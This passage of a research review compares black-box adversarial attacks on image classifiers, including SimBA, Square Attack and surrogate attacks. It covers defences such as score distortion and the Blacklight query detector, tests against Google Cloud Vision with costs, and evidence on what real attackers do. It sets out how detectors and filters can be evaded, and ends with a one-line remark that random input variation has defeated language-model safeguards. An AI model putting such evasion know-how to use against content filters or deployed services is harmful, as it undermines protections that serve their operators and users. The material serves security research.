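| None | | 98.0% | 99.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Input noise 0.01 | 1 point | 41.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Noise on raw scores | 0.6 points | 47.7% | 64.1% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
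| AAA, later version | 0.1 points | 38.1% | 43.4% | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Gradient Confusion | none | 28.1% | 30.7% | 0.9% | 4.2% |

Every defence weakened gradient estimation more than random search, most clearly under input noise. Gradient Confusion nearly removed the difference under the L-infinity limit. But Gradient Confusion was not always the strongest defence. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of the pictures against it and 26.7% against AAA.

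Javeri and colleagues' explanation of the defence accounts for only part of its effect. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, they measured an average angle of 25 to 28 degrees between the direction the defended scores suggest and the true one. A keep-or-reject rule with random directions and very small steps makes the wrong choice with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle in radians. At 28 degrees that is 16%, which should slow the attack but not stop it on two-thirds of the pictures, as the defence did. The query counts suggest that the search gets stuck, as it does against the Dashed Line Defense. Successful L-infinity Square Attacks took an average of 11 queries against the defended model and 112 against the undefended one, so almost all the successes against the defended model came at the start.

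The defence does not reduce accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the model's response time. It also distorts the scores more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise. In the worst case they reached 1.25, well above the intended limit of 0.5.

The test of Gradient Confusion against adapted attacks on ViT-B/16 was weak. One attack averaged ten readings, which cannot help against a defence that always gives the same answer. The other reversed direction when progress stalled. They succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of the pictures, both lower than the 33.8% for the unmodified L-infinity attack. Against AAA, reversing direction raised the success rate from 26.7% to 40.5%, so that attack was adapted to AAA. It remains unclear how well Gradient Confusion would hold up against an attack designed for it.

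Neither Gradient Confusion nor the Dashed Line Defense protects against label-only attacks, because both leave the predicted label unchanged. An attacker can ignore the false scores and search along the decision boundary, as they would if the provider withheld scores. Input noise affects labels as well as scores, so it can interfere with these attacks.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

The third approach is to look for the many nearly identical pictures that an attacker has to send to find a small perturbation. It doesn't alter the model's answers to ordinary users. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that stores a compact fingerprint of every query. The fingerprint is a set of hashes, which are short codes computed from parts of the picture and infeasible to reverse. Identical parts produce identical hashes. When a new picture shares more than a set number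 of hashes with any earlier one, the detector flags it as part of an attack.

SimBA's small steps are very easy for such a detector to spot. Suppose each hash covers a run of 50 neighbouring values in a picture with 150,528. A pixel step changes one value, so it can affect at most 50 of the roughly 150,000 possible hashes. A wave step changes nearly all the values, but by less than half a brightness level, so a detector that rounds them before hashing would produce nearly the same hashes. Square Attack changes at most 5% of the picture between one proposal and the next accepted version, and the 50 probes in an NES estimate all lie close to the same picture. More sophisticated searches therefore don't avoid detection unless they need very few queries.

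Li and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector against the score-based and label-only versions of NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, and ECO, a score-based search that doesn't estimate gradients. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 6 queries. The Boundary Attack took just under 40 queries on average to detect because it starts from a picture of a different class. For all the other attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries.

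That share matters because an attacker can open a new account after each ban. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls many accounts, and reject each suspicious query instead of relying on bans. None of the attacks succeeded under this rule. An earlier detector, which cleared its records after every detection, caught fewer than 2% of the queries, and persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

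Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the exact gradient at each query and so needed far fewer queries. Blacklight detected all the attacks modelled on one white-box method and 81% of those modelled on PGD, so even much better gradient estimation would not have reliably evaded it. Blacklight can't catch an attack that succeeds on its first query, because it has no earlier picture to compare it with. Square Attack's initial stripes fool VGG-16 on the first query for many pictures, and a transfer attack can also succeed on its first query.

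Blacklight's tests included neither SimBA nor Square Attack, so this report compares the two based on how they construct their queries. The detector depends on ordinary users rarely sending near-duplicates. That may be true of a service that labels unrelated photographs, but someone who submits video frames or several shots of the same scene could look like an attacker. The defender also has to clear old fingerprints eventually. Li and colleagues suggest doing so every day or two, so a patient attacker could spread their queries across these resets.

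Li and colleagues report that Blacklight withstood the countermeasures they tried, but adaptive attackers have since weakened detectors of this kind. Newer detectors use more than the similarity of individual pictures. Fu and colleagues cite two from 2025. *Query Provenance Analysis* examines how queries derive from one another, and *Mind the Gap* examines the updates between successive queries. Fu and colleagues point out that detection limits the number of queries an attacker can make, so a successful attack has to use few queries, even if each one takes a lot of computing. This favours hybrid attacks over SimBA, provided the attacker has a suitable surrogate.

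## Attacks on deployed systems

In most of the tests so far, the researchers ran the target model themselves. An outsider who attacks a commercial service has to pay for queries, sees only the output the company chooses to return, and doesn't know how the company processes a picture before classifying it. The usual target in published tests of such attacks is Google Cloud Vision.

### Tests on Google Cloud Vision

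In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) set a random 5% of a picture's colour values to fully off or fully on and submitted the result to the service. If the service still recognised the picture, they raised the noise in steps of 5% until it returned completely different labels. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, or about three noisy copies per picture, and 35% was enough for all of them. Hiding faces from the service took 23.8% noise on average across 40 portraits.

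People could still recognise the pictures, but the noise was obvious. In a 224-by-224 colour picture, 14.25% noise has an L2 norm of at least 73, compared with an average of 3.98 for SimBA's pixel attacks on ImageNet. The test therefore provides little evidence about small perturbations, but it is relevant to someone who only wants to get a banned picture past a filter.

Other crude changes also worked. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), Goodman and Wei used noise, rotation and the removal of colour. They succeeded about 100% of the time against Google, Microsoft and Clarifai and about 50% against Amazon. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that simple image processing succeeded about 100% of the time against services that detect violence, pornography or politicians.

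Guo and colleagues wanted changes too small to notice. They ran SimBA on 50 random pictures and counted a success when the service no longer returned any of its original top three labels. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the pictures within 5,000 calls, compared with 25% for the low-frequency boundary attack, which uses only labels. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 calls, 5,000 calls cost $7.50. They left out the other rival attacks because those could have cost up to $150 per picture.

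With 50 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 81% for a success rate of 70%, and roughly 15% to 38% for a rate of 25%. The gap is too large to be chance. However, it isn't good evidence for SimBA's search method, because the competing attack didn't use the scores that SimBA relied on. The size limit favored the competing attack, whose perturbations could be as large as the largest from any successful SimBA run. The test included no attack that estimates gradients from scores.

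The definition of success is also loose. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, the service gave a picture of a gazelle these labels: "Mammal" (92%), "Gazelle" (91%), "Vertebrate" (90%), "Wildlife" (87%), "Springbok" (87%), "Impala" (86%), "Fauna" (85%) and "Antelope" (83%). An attack could remove the first three and leave "Springbok", "Impala" and "Antelope", which still tell the user what kind of animal it is. Every label in the two papers' screenshots scored above 50%, which suggests that Google left out weaker ones. If so, an attack could "remove" a label by lowering its score from 87% to 49%.

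In another respect the test was harder than the ImageNet one, because three labels had to disappear instead of one losing first place. The 70% is therefore not comparable with SimBA's 98.6% on ResNet-50, but it does show that random search can make progress against a commercial model that returns only an incomplete list of scores. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) used the same definition of success and also tested only 50 pictures because of Google's charges. In one example, every panda-related label disappeared from a picture of a panda, so at least some of these successes were real mistakes by the service.

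#### Attacks with a surrogate

Attackers who used surrogate models needed far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a hybrid attack that used 20 surrogates and changed the service's top label on 91% of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture. A pure transfer attack in *StyLess* (2023) used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and changed the top label on 85.2% of 1,000 pictures. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per picture.

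| Attack on Google Cloud Vision | What counted as success | Pictures | Success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind noise (2017) | completely different labels | 100 | 100% with up to 35% noise | about 3 |
| SimBA (2019) | original top three labels gone | 50 | about 70% | up to 5,000 |
| Low-frequency boundary attack (2019) | original top three labels gone, within a size limit | 50 | 25% | up to 5,000 |
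| Hybrid attack, 20 surrogates (2022) | top label changed | 100 | 91% | 2.9 |
| Transfer attack, one surrogate (2023) | top label changed | 1,000 | 85.2% | 1 |

The surrogate attacks had the easiest goal. For the gazelle, they would have succeeded if "Gazelle" had overtaken "Mammal", a change of about one percentage point that leaves both labels correct. The hybrid attack could also change every colour value by 12 brightness levels, which allows an L2 norm of about 18. Google may have updated its model between the tests. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) says the service had become more robust over the years, although rotating a picture could still change its labels. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference between 5,000 and 2.9 queries comes from the surrogates.

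Targeted attacks are a stricter test, because swapping two correct labels doesn't count. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded with some targeted attacks on Google's service by estimating gradients, but they used an L-infinity limit of 0.1, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that using surrogate models reduced the number of queries for a targeted attack on the service to about 500.

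Even in a hybrid attack, the queries may contribute little. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) used 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test attacks that combine several surrogates. Refining the attacks with queries brought little or no benefit, and existing methods failed in harder settings. The Google results are consistent with this, since the transfer attack, which used no feedback from the service, did almost as well as the hybrid.

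### What the service returns and what it costs

A service that returns only labels blocks the usual form of SimBA, which relies on scores, but not every query attack. *PuriDefense* (2024) describes a Boundary Attack on Google Cloud Vision that ignored the scores and removed "dog" from the top five labels, though the example involved only one picture.

Google returns scores, but they are less informative than those of a laboratory model. Ilyas and colleagues found that the number of labels varied from picture to picture and that the scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor the network's raw outputs. SimBA can still use them because it only compares scores with each other. Rounding the scores would make the attack harder. SimBA's pixel attacks on ResNet-50 took about 400 accepted steps on average. If that many steps lower a label's score from 90% to 50%, each one lowers it by about 0.1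 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages would hide almost every step. Rounding, like added noise, would hinder Square Attack less.

A few thousand queries are affordable at recent prices. In April 2026, Google Cloud still gave users 1,000 free units a month, where a unit is one feature, such as labelling, applied to one image. Its *Vision API Product Search pricing* listed $4.50 per 1,000 images in June 2026 for a related service that searches a catalogue of product pictures. Oracle charged $0.25 per 1,000 images for classification in March 2025. At Oracle's price, 5,000 queries cost $1.25, and the 123,407 queries that the Boundary Attack averaged in the 2019 ImageNet comparison cost about $31, compared with $185 at Google's 2019 price.

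The value of saving queries depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. For one picture, a surrogate saves at most $7.50 compared with 5,000 SimBA queries at Google's 2019 price, which hardly justifies the time needed to set it up. For 10,000 pictures, the SimBA queries could cost $75,000, while 2.9 queries per picture would cost about $44 in total.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, measured how long services took to answer:

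| Service | One query | 20 queries sent together | 5,000 queries, one at a time | 5,000 queries, 20 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 0.45 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 37 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Imagga | 1.7 seconds | 22 seconds | 2.3 hours | 1.5 hours |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Sending queries together saved a lot of time at Google but little at Imagga, where the total time grew almost in proportion to the number of queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit the way cloud services spread requests over several computers, but this depends on the service. A limit on requests per minute would remove much of the advantage.

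Wu and colleagues also adapted SimBA to test a batch of directions for one picture at the same time and then add all the helpful ones. This works as long as the score is close to linear, because the effects then add up. The attacker has to test both signs of every direction, which takes two queries per direction instead of about 1.5, so the method saves time but costs more money.

The company can also keep a record of every query. An attacker who works on many pictures at once may still be detected, since the detector in *Mind the Gap* (2025) sorts incoming pictures into sequences by similarity and examines each sequence separately.

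### Processing that the attacker cannot see

Wu and colleagues argue that laboratory tests exaggerate how well black-box attacks work because researchers often add the perturbation at the wrong point. In a typical test, the researcher shrinks a picture to the size the network expects, adds the perturbation, and passes the exact pixel values to the network. An attacker targeting a deployed service has to alter the original picture and save it as a file. The service then decodes the file and shrinks the picture, and both steps can remove part of the perturbation.

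Shrinking an image is a particular problem for attacks that change single pixels. Suppose a service reduces a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224 by plain bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones. The 50,176 new pixels depend on at most about 200,000 of the original million, so at least about 80% of single-pixel changes have no effect on the score. An attacker who estimates gradients would find a gradient of zero at all those pixels. Squares and broad waves survive shrinking better because they cover many neighbouring pixels.

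The file format also matters, because JPEG compression discards some fine detail, which may include the perturbation. An attacker can avoid this if the service accepts uncompressed files. The screenshot of SimBA's attack on the camera picture shows a BMP file, which normally stores colour values exactly. The attacker still can't control what the service does after it receives the file.

*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Wu and colleagues, measured the effect of these steps by attacking VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 both locally and through the group's own online service, DeepAPI. Wu and colleagues allowed each attack up to 1,000 queries per image and an L-infinity change of up to 0.05. Through the service, Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries, and Bandits' success rate fell sharply.

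SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of the pictures, but it did equally badly on the local models, so the service didn't cause the low success rate. With 1,000 queries, the attacker can test about 670 directions, and the L-infinity limit means each pixel step changes one colour value by at most 0.05. The result doesn't contradict the 70% success rate on Google, where the attacker had five times as many queries and no L-infinity limit. It also can't show whether hidden processing reduces SimBA's success rate less than Bandits', because SimBA rarely succeeded even on the local models.

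DeepAPI realistically imitates a commercial service, but Wu and colleagues knew which networks it ran and could compare the two conditions directly. Testing 100 pictures still took 120 hours, and they estimated that 1,000 could take more than 50 days. This helps explain why tests on real services use so few pictures.

A company can also add processing specifically to remove perturbations. Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy pictures before submitting them, and Google's service then returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. The service had labelled the noisy gazelle picture "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower", but after filtering it returned all eight original labels. Goodman and Wei also report an effective defence against the simple changes they tested. Google could have introduced such a filter at any time without announcing it, and an attacker would notice only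 that some changes had stopped working. But a filter against scattered noise wouldn't necessarily remove SimBA's smooth waves, and neither paper tested an attacker who adapts to the filter.

### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all these attacks to test the services. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked what criminals do and argued that they mostly use simple tricks. The idea for the paper came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry seemed unconcerned about the large academic literature on adversarial examples. Several remarked that "real attackers guess".

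Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures of AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. From the rest, they analysed 100 evasive pages and found decades-old tricks. The cropped, masked and blurred images that Vassilev and colleagues describe are tricks of this kind, and a phisher can think of cropping a logo without querying a detector thousands of times.

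Their second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The result depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so an attacker trying to run SimBA on the model would have trouble even finding out whether a change had helped.

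The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of what an attack requires because they exclude the attacker's working time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that they found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a monetary cost and none measured human effort.

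This is good evidence that simple tricks work and that criminals use them, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more elaborate. An incident enters the database only if somebody notices and reports it, and a successful adversarial example may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The phishing sample was a sensible place to look for attacks like SimBA, which stop as soon as the prediction changes and so leave the input near the decision boundary. But attackers who continued until the detector was confidently wrong would not appear in it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on a slide near the end of their talk.

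The evidence also does not show that criminals prefer simple query attacks to gradient estimation. Cropping a logo requires no search, so SimBA is already an elaborate attack by comparison. The argument does support judging attacks by the total effort they require, which favours SimBA over methods that take days to build when the attacker has only a few inputs to change.

Later observations of phishing also point to methods other than small perturbations. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed the security systems of five companies and were reported by employees over ten months. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool to get around cloaking, in which a website hides its harmful content from automated scanners. Cloaking makes an adversarial example unnecessary, because the detector never receives the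 page shown to the victim. Because the sample contains only reported messages, it leaves out any that fooled the recipient as well as the filter.

The argument has spread to other areas of security, though not always with new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the measurements they use depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely, as they could a pixel in an image. The paper considers blind changes the most practical attack because they need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder has used gradients.

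The main attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates. The paper acknowledges that real attackers may not compute gradients, but notes that they could choose the candidates at random and keep the best one. An attacker without gradients can therefore still search systematically, though the paper assumes such an attacker and doesn't report observing one. Repeated random variation of inputs has also defeated the safeguards of language models.
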